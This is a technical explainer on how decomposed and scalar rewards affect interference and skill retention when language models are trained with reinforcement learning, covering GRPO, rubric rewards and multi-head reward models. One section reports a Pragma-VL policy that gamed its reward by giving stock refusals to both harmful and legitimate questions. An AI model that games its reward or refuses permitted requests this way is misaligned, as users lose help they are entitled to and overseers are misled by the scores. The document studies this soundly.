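# Decomposed and scalar rewards: effects on interference between training objectives and on retained skills

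## How a reward trains a language model, and where it can be split

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, and they use it for mathematics and coding as well as for safety, tone and medical advice.

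An answer's reward is the score it receives. This score may come from one overall verdict or from separate checks of qualities such as accuracy, format, safety and brevity. Researchers who split the reward into separate checks hope to reduce interference, in which training improves some of its target objectives but worsens others. They also hope to improve retention, so that the model keeps more of the skills it had before this training. Whether splitting the reward does either depends heavily on where in the training procedure the split happens.

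### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and so, token by token, to every possible answer to a prompt. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as this probability distribution over answers.

Much of the recent work on split rewards builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO drops the second model and compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

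The policy first writes a group of G answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a well-known reasoning model, used 16. Each answer then gets a reward. The reward may come from a fixed rule such as a comparison with the known solution, from a reward model (a model that has learned from preferences or ratings to score answers), or from a judge (a language model with instructions to check the answer). The algorithm turns the rewards r_1 to r_G into advantages:

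A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer shares that advantage, so the update raises the probabilities of all its tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much the objective can gain from changing any one token's probability before the policy generates new answers.

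Suppose the prompt is to compute 17 × 6 and put the result in a box. One rule gives a point for the right number, another gives a point for the box, and the reward is the sum.

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102, in a box | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 102, no box | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 112, in a box | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 112, no box | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the highest and lowest rewards give advantages of ±1.41. (Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G, which would give ±1.22.) The update moves the policy toward the boxed 102 and away from the unboxed 112. The other two answers, one correct but unboxed and the other boxed but wrong, contribute nothing to the update because both earned a total reward equal to the mean.

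Developers vary the formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the mean but skips the division, so the advantages here would be +1, 0, 0 and −1, and the tie would remain. If all four answers had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, only the KL penalty would still change the model.

That penalty is the other half of the GRPO objective. KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training. GRPO estimates it at each token as

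π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

where π is the probability that the policy now gives the token and π_ref the probability under the reference model. A token whose probability has not changed costs nothing. One that has gone from 25% to 50% costs about 0.19. The algorithm multiplies this cost by a coefficient β and subtracts it from what the policy is trying to maximise, so a shift in probability has to earn enough reward to pay for itself. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* to 0.001, a fortyfold difference.

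Training measures the KL penalty only on answers to the training prompts, so the penalty protects unrelated skills indirectly at best. The reference model can also change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps, which slows drift but does not tie the final model to the original. Some developers omit the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that performance in mathematics can improve with a weak penalty or none, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a science and mathematics model, dropped the penalty because the reference model did not fit in the memory of the two processors used for training.

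*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) warns that this habit may make forgetting worse. The penalty also helps keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without it when rewards were sparse. But those experiments trained models from scratch and penalised distance from a recent snapshot of the policy, so they provide little evidence about how the penalty affects previously learned skills.

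### Scalar, monolithic and decomposed rewards

A scalar reward is a single number that reaches the update, however it was produced. A monolithic reward is a scalar reward that comes from one overall judgement of quality, without separate checks. A decomposed reward consists of several criteria, which are properties of the answer that the scorer scores separately. The developer may add up these scores before the update, so a reward can be both decomposed and scalar, as in the box example.

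The distinction is easiest to see with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for one prompt or a class of prompts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models for medicine and science with several kinds of reward. Their monolithic baseline asks a judge to rate the whole answer from 1 to 10. Their "explicit" rubric reward asks the judge for a yes or no on each criterion and computes the weighted share of criteria met:

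r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. With their weights, an answer that meets an essential criterion (1.0) and an optional one (0.3) but misses an important one (0.7) earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. In a hybrid they call implicit aggregation, the judge receives the full rubric but returns one overall rating instead of a score for each criterion.

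Either way, the algorithm gets one number per answer. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) write of their own method, "The optimizer receives only a scalar reward". They claim that the rubric provides a better measurement behind that number, with more ways for an answer to be partly right. In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe the same arrangement as a defect, because answers with quite different strengths and weaknesses can get identical rewards. The two tied answers in the table are an example.

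Turning several rewards into one number is called scalarization, and the method can change an answer's advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* summed accuracy and format rewards with equal weight for its first model, and included a further reward for keeping to one language when it trained the next. *Aryabhata 2* multiplies accuracy by format. Multiplication would give the four answers in the table rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and advantages of +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the other three. The unboxed 102, which was neutral under addition, would now count as a failure, even though the checks are the same.

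Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. Some judges return graded scores, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the gap between the scores for a met and an unmet criterion can differ from one criterion to the next. If a judge gives accuracy 0.9 when it is met and 0.1 when it is not, but gives tone 0.6 and 0.4, accuracy changes an equally weighted sum four times as much as tone does.

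### Where a reward can be split

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *ORPG* that methods for training on several rewards differ in the stage at which they combine them. Once a method merges the rewards, later steps can no longer treat them separately. There are five stages at which a method can keep them separate.

The reward can first be split at the judging stage, where the scorer checks each criterion separately. A formula then combines the results, and ordinary GRPO trains the model on the combined score. The reward in the table above is split only at this stage.

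The reward can also be split at the next step, normalisation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the advantage formula to each reward separately, then adds the results. In the box example, the four answers get +1, +1, −1 and −1 for accuracy and +1, −1, +1 and −1 for format. The totals are +2, 0, 0 and −2, so the second and third answers are still tied. With equal weights, separate normalisation changes the relative standing of answers within a group only if the rewards differ in spread, as they would if nearly every answer had a box and few had the right number. It can also change how much one prompt counts relative to another.

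A method can also split the credit within an answer. Zhu and colleagues divide each answer's advantage into one signed share per criterion. With equal weights and their version of the formula, which omits the standard deviation, the unboxed 102 gets +0.25 for accuracy and −0.25 for format. These shares would cancel if they were spread evenly over all tokens. Zhu and colleagues instead concentrate each share on the tokens that seem relevant to its criterion, so one update can reinforce the arithmetic and discourage the unboxed final line. *DeepSeekMath* had already tried rewards for individual reasoning steps, but it did not split those rewards by criterion.

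At a later stage, a method can keep the gradients separate. A gradient is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises an objective fastest. Fang and colleagues compute one gradient per reward and compare them before updating the weights. If two gradients point in opposing directions, a step along one worsens the other's objective, which is called gradient conflict. If helpfulness and safety have equal priority, the method removes the opposing part from both gradients. If correctness has priority over brevity, it changes only the brevity gradient. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a related scheme that divides the criteria into groups and trains on the groups in turn.

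The most complete split is to train separate policies and join them at the end. *Rewarded soups* (2023) trains one policy per reward and then interpolates between their weights. Large developers more often divide the work by subject than by criterion. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five experts, in areas such as software engineering and terminal use, whose token probabilities guide a single student model on answers the student writes. It uses this method to avoid a "see-saw effect" in simpler ways of merging, where improving one domain may degrade another. Joining the parts can still bring conflict back, because supervision from several teachers may be incompatible, as *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) notes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also trains specialists and distils their output into one model, but follows this with a single stage of reinforcement learning that mixes domains,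 partly to avoid forgetting.

### The argument for splitting

The case for decomposed rewards, when it reaches as far as retained skills, has four premises.

1. The quality of an answer consists of criteria that a scorer can check apart from one another.
2. Separate checks are more reliable than one overall judgement.
3. Keeping the results of those checks apart reduces interference between objectives.
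4. Less interference means fewer lost skills.

A claim about retention depends on all four premises, while a claim about interference alone depends only on the first three. Any one of the four can be false even if the others are true.

Rubric designers assume the first premise. Gunjal and colleagues require that an annotator or judge be able to assess each item in isolation. The premise fails if an answer's quality depends partly on how its contents fit together or suit the person asking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical experiment that may illustrate this failure. Training a small model on summed criteria raised its coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1, while the appropriateness of its answers fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Combining the same criteria differently partly restored appropriateness, so the criteria may not be the only cause.

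*Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) gives the usual reason for the second premise, which is that a judge giving an overall score must combine many dimensions into one number, whereas a verdict on a single criterion is simpler to obtain. Bhattarai and colleagues add a statistical argument. If M equally weighted criteria have independent errors of equal variance, the error in their average has 1/M the variance of the error in a single criterion. They concede that averaging does not remove errors shared across criteria. The argument also assumes that an overall judgement is about as noisy as a single check, which has to be measured.

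The reliability of language-model judges can mean agreement with one another or agreement with people. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), replacing free-form scores with a fixed checklist raised the rank correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82, but the comparison with human experts has not yet been done. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics increased agreement among judges but not their agreement with people.

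The tied answers give the third premise intuitive support, because an algorithm that receives only the sum cannot act on which criterion succeeded. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* argues more formally that adding criteria together shrinks the variation in reward between answers and so weakens the signal from each criterion. Standard GRPO rescales rewards by their standard deviation, which would undo a uniform shrinkage but could not recover which criterion succeeded. The objectives may also genuinely conflict. If a safe answer needs three caveats and a brief one has room for none, scoring safety and brevity separately exposes the conflict but does not remove it.

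The last premise links interference, which affects objectives that the current training rewards, to forgetting, which affects skills that it does not reward. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) treats the two as one phenomenon, on the grounds that reinforcement learning in a second domain typically lowers performance in the first. In *Retaining by Doing*, however, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). They attribute this to the policy learning from its own answers, rather than to the KL penalty or the way the algorithm estimates advantages. If they are right, removing every conflict between the rewarded criteria might do little to change what the model forgets.

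## One reward model for everything, or one for each quality

### The dispute over scalar rewards

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and the abilities that come with it. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues objected specifically to the assumption that the reward can be a single number.

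Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar. They hold that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treat methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and argue that a general method for maximising cumulative scalar reward would solve those cases too.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot reach every sensible compromise. Suppose a model can give three answers to a risky question. One scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a compromise scores 0.4 on both. A developer may well prefer the compromise, but it cannot rank first under any weighted sum. With weights w and 1 − w, the compromise always gets 0.4, while the better of the two extremes gets at least 0.5.

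This objection applies to weighted sums but not to all scalar rewards. If the reward is the lower of an answer's two scores, the compromise gets 0.4 and the extremes get 0, and the reward is still one number. Taking the lower score fails when the developer wants balance across many answers instead of within each one. No reward given answer by answer can make an even mix of the two extremes score higher than both of them, because the expected reward of the mix is the average of theirs.

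Their other example is lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by one objective and uses the next only to break ties. No single real-valued score can represent this ordering if both objectives vary continuously. But scores for language-model answers are often coarser. If safety is 0 or 1 and helpfulness is a whole number from 0 to 10, then 11 × safety + helpfulness reproduces the ordering that puts safety first.

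Vamplew and colleagues reply that a list of rewards is more general than a single reward, because a single reward is a list with one entry. A method for lists therefore also handles scalars, but not the reverse. That is correct, but an agent with a list still has to choose between actions, and they describe it as maximising some measure of utility over the list. Where that utility is a single number, the two sides mostly disagree about when to combine the rewards and whether the learner should first receive them separately.

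Whether a scalar can express a goal is a separate question from whether a learner can work out the goal from the scalar, and the reply is stronger on the second question. In the box example, the sum expresses "both count equally" but doesn't show which check each tied answer passed. The algorithm could still learn both habits from enough varied answers, since each habit raises the total, so the main drawback is slower learning.

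Receiving only the total reward is a greater disadvantage if the goal changes, because the agent has no basis for adapting quickly to new weights. An agent that receives separate rewards can learn about each of them, including those that currently count for little, and can adapt almost at once when the weights change.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward could produce some of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list, such as knowledge, imitation and language. But they think that sophisticated uses of language, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust, are far more likely to come from several objectives. They also point to animals, in which pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. This example also gives some support to a single reward, because on their own account evolution produced animals with many drives by optimising only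 reproductive fitness.

### Interference inside a reward model

A reward model is a learner too, so objectives can interfere inside it before anyone trains a policy. Developers usually train one on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is the model's score for an answer and σ converts the gap between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If 70% of raters prefer a direct answer to a refusal, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If half the raters are judging helpfulness and choose the direct answer, while the other half are judging harmlessness and choose the refusal, the best-fitting gap is zero. The model then gives no guidance on that pair.

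Real datasets seldom contain such direct contradictions. The helpfulness pairs might be about recipes and the harmlessness pairs about weapons, and a large enough model could learn a different rule for each. Any interference would then come from the two rules competing for the same weights.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for this competition in 54 small reward models. They started from six base models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, the largest of which has 1.7 billion parameters. From each base model they trained a helpful specialist, a harmless specialist and a mixed model, with three random seeds for each. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset that already separates helpfulness pairs from harmlessness pairs.

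The mixed models were less accurate than the specialists when each model was tested on held-out pairs of the kind it had trained on. At the smallest SmolLM2 size, the mixed model chose correctly 64.4% of the time, against 70.3% for the helpful specialist and 70.6% for the harmless one. At 1.7 billion parameters, the gap nearly closed, with 73.2% against 74.5% and 73.8%. That pattern would fit a shortage of capacity in the smaller models, but GPT-2 did not follow it. The largest mixed GPT-2 model scored 64.7%, against 69.1% and 72.1% for the specialists. It is not known whether the gap persists in much larger reward models.

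Tanwar and Atanasova also define a measure that they call behavioural retention:

Retention = |C_mixed ∩ (C_helpful ∪ C_harmless)| / |C_helpful ∪ C_harmless|

Each C is the set of test items that a model scores correctly. The measure takes the items that at least one specialist solves and gives the share that the mixed model also solves. It compares separately trained models, so despite its name it does not measure how much of an earlier skill survives training. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, with wide variation. The table gives some of the scores alongside each model's accuracy.

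| Test | Retention | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard (ordinary instructions) | 0.96 | 96% | 16% | 94% |
| Refusals Offensive (should refuse) | 0.87 | 19% | 99% | 87% |
| XSTest Should Respond (harmless but alarming wording) | 0.68 | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| Factuality | 0.40 | 28% | 33% | 27% |
| Do Not Answer (should refuse) | 0.33 | 11% | 89% | 31% |
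| LLMBar Neighbor (polished answer to the wrong question) | 0.24 | 23% | 74% | 21% |

Retention was high for plain instruction-following and some kinds of refusal, but low on adversarial tests such as LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves coarse behaviour but degrades more specialised behaviour.

Retention is measured against a generous standard, because two specialists with opposite habits will solve most items between them. If all three models guessed at random between two answers, retention would be about 0.5, since the third model would be right on half of the items that at least one of the other two got right. A score of 0.24 is therefore worse than guessing. The mixed model chose the wrong LLMBar answer about as consistently as the helpful specialist did.

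The harmless specialist's 74% on that test is also doubtful evidence of a skill. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute it to greater robustness against misleading answers. But the specialist was right on only 16% of the AlpacaEval Hard pairs, where the better answer is usually the more helpful one. A model that marked down any answer that looked helpful would get both scores, so the mixed model may have lost a crude bias that happened to suit the test.

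Do Not Answer and XSTest provide better evidence of interference. Do Not Answer contains requests that a model should refuse, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound alarming, so a good reward model could do well on both. The mixed model scored well below the better specialist on each.

Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the neurons in the models that respond most strongly to each kind of data. The helpful and harmless specialists shared about 50% of these neurons (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), compared with 30% for random selections from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered harmlessness scores by 10 points and helpfulness scores by 4.4. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice the size of either objective-specific group, which explains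 some of this difference but probably not most of it.

To test whether the shared neurons were in conflict, they copied activations from each specialist into the mixed model and recorded whether the two copies moved its accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, a difference too small to be strong evidence. The evidence for an internal conflict is therefore much stronger for harmlessness.

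These results do not show that two specialists would make a better reward. Each does badly on much of the other's specialty, so a developer would need a rule for combining them. Tanwar and Atanasova did not test such a rule or train a policy with any of these models.

### Single-head, sequential and parallel reward models

In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies and compared three reward model designs for a system that handles both images and text. All three designs use the same 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They differ in their "heads", the small networks that turn the base model's internal representation into scores.

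The single-head model predicts one overall score. The sequential model first learns separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores, then freezes that part and trains a small network to combine them. The parallel model learns helpfulness, harmlessness and the overall score together. In every case, GRPO trains the policy on the overall score alone, so any separation of helpfulness and harmlessness happens only within the reward model.

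On pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2 points, the overall score ranked the better answer higher 79.1% of the time for the single-head model, 85.5% for the sequential model and 96.3% for the parallel model. The resulting policies differed even more. In the table, the first two columns are win rates on the BeaverTails-V benchmark, with the untrained model at 50%. Attack success is how often attempts to elicit harmful content worked. The last two columns come from SIUO, a test that pairs images and questions that are safe separately but risky together.

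| Reward model | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Attack success (lower is better) | SIUO effective | SIUO safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| Single-head | 13.9% | 29.1% | 37.3% | 46.7% | 41.9% |
| Sequential | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.5% | 95.8% | 39.2% |
| Parallel | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% | 95.2% | 63.5% |

The policy trained on the single-head reward learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate questions. Its attack success rate fell, as one would expect of a model that refuses so often. Wen and colleagues describe the stock refusals as reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good.

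Developers have trained useful policies on single-head reward models for years, so the collapse should not be taken as the normal result of using one. A reward model that ranks 79% of pairs correctly is also not obviously useless. The policy seems to have found one particular loophole, and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, or an earlier stop, might have prevented the collapse. Wen and colleagues don't report how much the policies' results varied over repeated runs, so the collapse could also be one bad run.

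They had evidently seen the loophole before. They replaced some of the rejected answers in the training pairs (10% in one place in the paper, 15% in another) with formulaic answers from a single-objective model, so that the reward model would learn to give such answers low scores. They report using the same data for all three designs. If so, the single-head model failed despite this protection, which is some evidence against that design.

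The comparison also confounds the number of heads with the amount of supervision. The single head learns from overall scores, while the parallel model also learns from separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same answers. The parallel model's advantage may come from those extra labels. If so, that would still be a reason to collect separate judgements, but it would be little evidence on whether a scalar reward is too narrow for the policy.

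The sequential model had a different problem. Its final network receives only the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but Wen and colleagues weight those scores according to the question. An answer scoring 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness gets 2 overall if the question is harmless and 1 if it falls in a grey area, and the network cannot reliably tell these cases apart. Wen and colleagues attribute the model's weaker performance to errors carried over from the first stage. But its separate scores were quite accurate, at 92.6% for helpfulness and 87.9% for harmlessness, so the missing information about the question seems at least as likely a cause.

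The figures in the parallel row come from the full Pragma-VL system, which includes an earlier round of training on visual risks. The paper does not specify whether the other two policies had that round, so the comparison may favor the parallel reward. The ordering probably does not depend on the extra round, because the parallel reward still reached 58.5% for helpfulness and 65.1% for harmlessness without it.

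Wen and colleagues also give a proof that the parallel design must have lower error than the other two. The proof relies mainly on the idea that labels for several qualities carry more statistical information than labels for one. The result applies in the limit of very large datasets and assumes that extra objectives only add information. But Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models suggest that a second objective can interfere with the first, at least when both share one head. The proof's last step is weak too, because it puts an upper bound on how often the model misjudges preferences, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee fewer mistakes.

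### When a single model does as well

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and had a large language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on each rule. They then trained reward models with one head per rule and compared them with single-head models on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

With FsfairX as the base model, splitting the reward from one head into ten equally weighted heads lowered the score slightly, from 79.3% to 77.7%. With Skywork as the base, the same split raised the score from 82.7% to 85.5%. Li and colleagues also report single-head models that scored much lower, at 72.4% and 66.6%, but these are a poor comparison because, unlike the split models, they did not start from an already trained reward model.

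Their own weighting did better than either. It gives less weight to rules whose ratings are widely scattered:

w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j/τ)

H_k is the entropy of rule k's ratings, which is highest when every rating is equally common, and τ (set to 2) controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. Two rules with entropies of 1 and 2 would get weights of about 62% and 38%. The weighting is based on a correlation in the paper's data, where the rules with the most scattered ratings agreed least with human preferences. With these weights, the split model reached 83.1% on the FsfairX base and 88.5% on Skywork.

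On FsfairX, changing the weights on the same ten heads made a difference of 5.4 points, compared with 1.6 points between the single-head model and the equally weighted one. Even random weights scored higher than equal weights, at 80.6%.

This result and that of the largest SmolLM2 model, which came within about a point of its specialists, are some evidence that a single reward model can perform about as well as specialists. The evidence is limited because both comparisons measure how well reward models rank existing answers. Pragma-VL's single-head model also ranked most pairs correctly, but the policy trained with it still collapsed.

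### What several reward models cost

Scoring each quality separately requires labels for each quality. Li and colleagues have about 70,000 pairs of answers, so collecting one preference per pair would take about 70,000 judgements, whereas rating both answers on ten rules takes about 1.4 million. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o score six answers to each question on two qualities, and repeated this five times, for a total of 60 scores per question. Using a language model as the rater makes this affordable, but its errors then pass into every head.

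The extra computation depends on how much the models share. Separate heads on a common base add little, because the base processes each answer once, whereas fully separate models must each process every answer. Pragma-VL's policy training scored 1.28 million answers, from 20,000 prompts with 32 answers each and two passes through the data. With separate 7-billion-parameter models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each of those answers would need two evaluations. The models would also no longer share weights, which would remove one source of interference, but also any benefit that training on one objective could bring to the other.

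Someone also has to choose the weights. Li and colleagues point out that searching for the best weights on the benchmark risks tuning the model to the test. Training a network to set them requires more data. Wen and colleagues have GPT-4o pick from five settings, which range from helpfulness alone for harmless questions to harmlessness alone for dangerous ones. They then adjust its choice according to how much the repeated ratings disagree.

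A single reward model trained on mixed preferences also weights the different qualities, but implicitly. The weights depend on how many preference pairs of each kind the dataset contains and how the raters resolved conflicts between qualities. To change the weights, a developer has to change the data and retrain the reward model. If each quality has its own score, the developer can instead change the formula that combines the scores.

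## Checking criteria one by one with a rubric

Training a reward model for each quality takes thousands of labelled answers. With a rubric, a developer instead lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain and has an existing language model check for each item.

### From a question to a reward

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction works out to 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of quantity), but the recommended dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

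GPT-4o used the question and the reference answer to write seven criteria in four categories, and each criterion's category determines its weight. Pitfall criteria describe likely mistakes, and an answer earns their points by avoiding those mistakes. The last two columns of the table show how a judge might mark two invented answers. Answer A works through the arithmetic and recommends giving all 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but shows no calculation.

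| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | no | no |
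| Does not overlook the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | no | yes |

Explicit aggregation rewards an answer with the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Answer A earns 2.4 out of 5.3, or 0.45, and answer B earns 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49. A scores nearly as well as B despite recommending five times the safe dose, because the points it earns for arithmetic offset those it loses for dangerous advice. A developer could prevent this with a gate that withholds the other points unless the dose is right.

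In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, including the category labels, but returns only an overall rating from 1 to 10. It can give answer A a 2 if it treats the overdose as decisive, and nobody has to choose numerical weights. But the training run has no record of which criteria each answer met.

### Rubrics against overall ratings

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. Training with the implicit rubric reward improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with training on an overall rating without a rubric. These are relative gains, so the 7% gain is only a few percentage points.

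The implicit reward also did better overall than the explicit one. Gunjal and colleagues plot the explicit scores but don't print them, so the exact gap is unknown. They suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. The result is some evidence against splitting the reward, because a single rating worked better than separate verdicts. Both rewards use the same written criteria, so the benefit may come mainly from telling the judge what to look for.

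A smaller experiment supports this reading. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. Every reward in the table is one overall rating, and the rewards differ only in the information given to the judge.

| What the judge sees besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The prompt only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
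| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone provides about two-thirds of the gain from the best rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric reward significantly outperforms a rating based on a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

The policy still reached 31.9% when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, so the benefit of rubrics does not come only from a stronger model's knowledge. Writing the criteria down seems to help a judge even when the writer knows less than the judge. Some of this advantage may be specific to HealthBench, which itself scores answers against checklists.

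Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four criteria for every prompt, asking whether the answer was accurate, complete, concise and useful. The judge checked each criterion separately, with equal weights, and the resulting policy did worse than those trained with prompt-specific rubrics. The exact weights mattered less than whether the criteria were specific to the prompt. Removing the category labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, whereas keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

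Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) provide a second comparison, with explicit aggregation, in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their rubrics can also give undesirable properties negative weights, and the score is the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights only. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts and, in separate runs, on expert science and mathematics problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed competitor, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

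| Test | Overall rating | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric score | 58.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Expert rubric score | 36.7 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 42.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Human-written rubrics beat the overall rating on every test. The model-written rubrics better isolate the effect of checking criteria separately, because o3-mini both wrote them and gave the overall ratings. Their results were about two points higher than the overall rating's on GPQA-Diamond, nearly three points lower on AlpacaEval, and similar elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the criteria, but it suggests that much of the advantage of human-written rubrics comes from the criteria people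 chose to include.

### Why separate checks might give a cleaner signal

When a judge compares two stories on ten qualities at once and prefers the first, that preference is weak evidence of which story is more original, because the first may have won on plot or style. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) call this criterion dilution and calculate its size in *Rubric Curriculum RL*.

They assume that a judge who compares the stories on criterion m alone prefers the first with probability

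p_s = σ(βΔ_m)

where Δ_m is the true gap in quality on that criterion, β is the judge's sensitivity to gaps, and σ converts the result into a probability. A holistic judge, who compares everything at once, prefers the first story with probability

p_h = σ(β(α_m Δ_m + Z_m))

where α_m is the criterion's share of the overall judgement and Z_m is the combined effect of all the other criteria. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. For the gap Δ_m, the ratio of the information in a holistic verdict to that in a separate one is

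I_h / I_s = α_m² × p_h(1 − p_h) / [p_s(1 − p_s)]

When both comparisons are close, the second factor is about 1. With ten equally important criteria, α_m is 1/10, so the holistic verdict carries about one-hundredth as much information about originality.

This result concerns a single verdict about a single criterion, so it holds even if errors on different criteria are correlated. It does assume that the judge is as sensitive to originality alone as to overall quality. If the judge were only half as sensitive to originality, the advantage would fall from 100 times to 25 times. Some judges may well find it easier to choose the better story than to judge originality on its own.

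The hundredfold advantage also shrinks once a formula adds the criteria together. Ten separate verdicts with independent errors carry about ten times as much information about the total as one holistic verdict, but under the same assumptions, so do ten independent holistic verdicts. Ten separate checks therefore give a better total than ten holistic ones only if asking different questions makes the errors more independent than repeating one question, or if the judge is more accurate on narrower questions.

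The noise-averaging argument of Bhattarai and colleagues, which assumes independent errors, gives a similar tenfold improvement for ten equally weighted criteria. With unequal weights, the error in the weighted average has variance

τ² / M_eff, where M_eff = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

Here τ² is the variance of the error in a single criterion's score, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and M_eff is the effective number of criteria. For the seven criteria in the bicarbonate rubric, M_eff is about 6.4.

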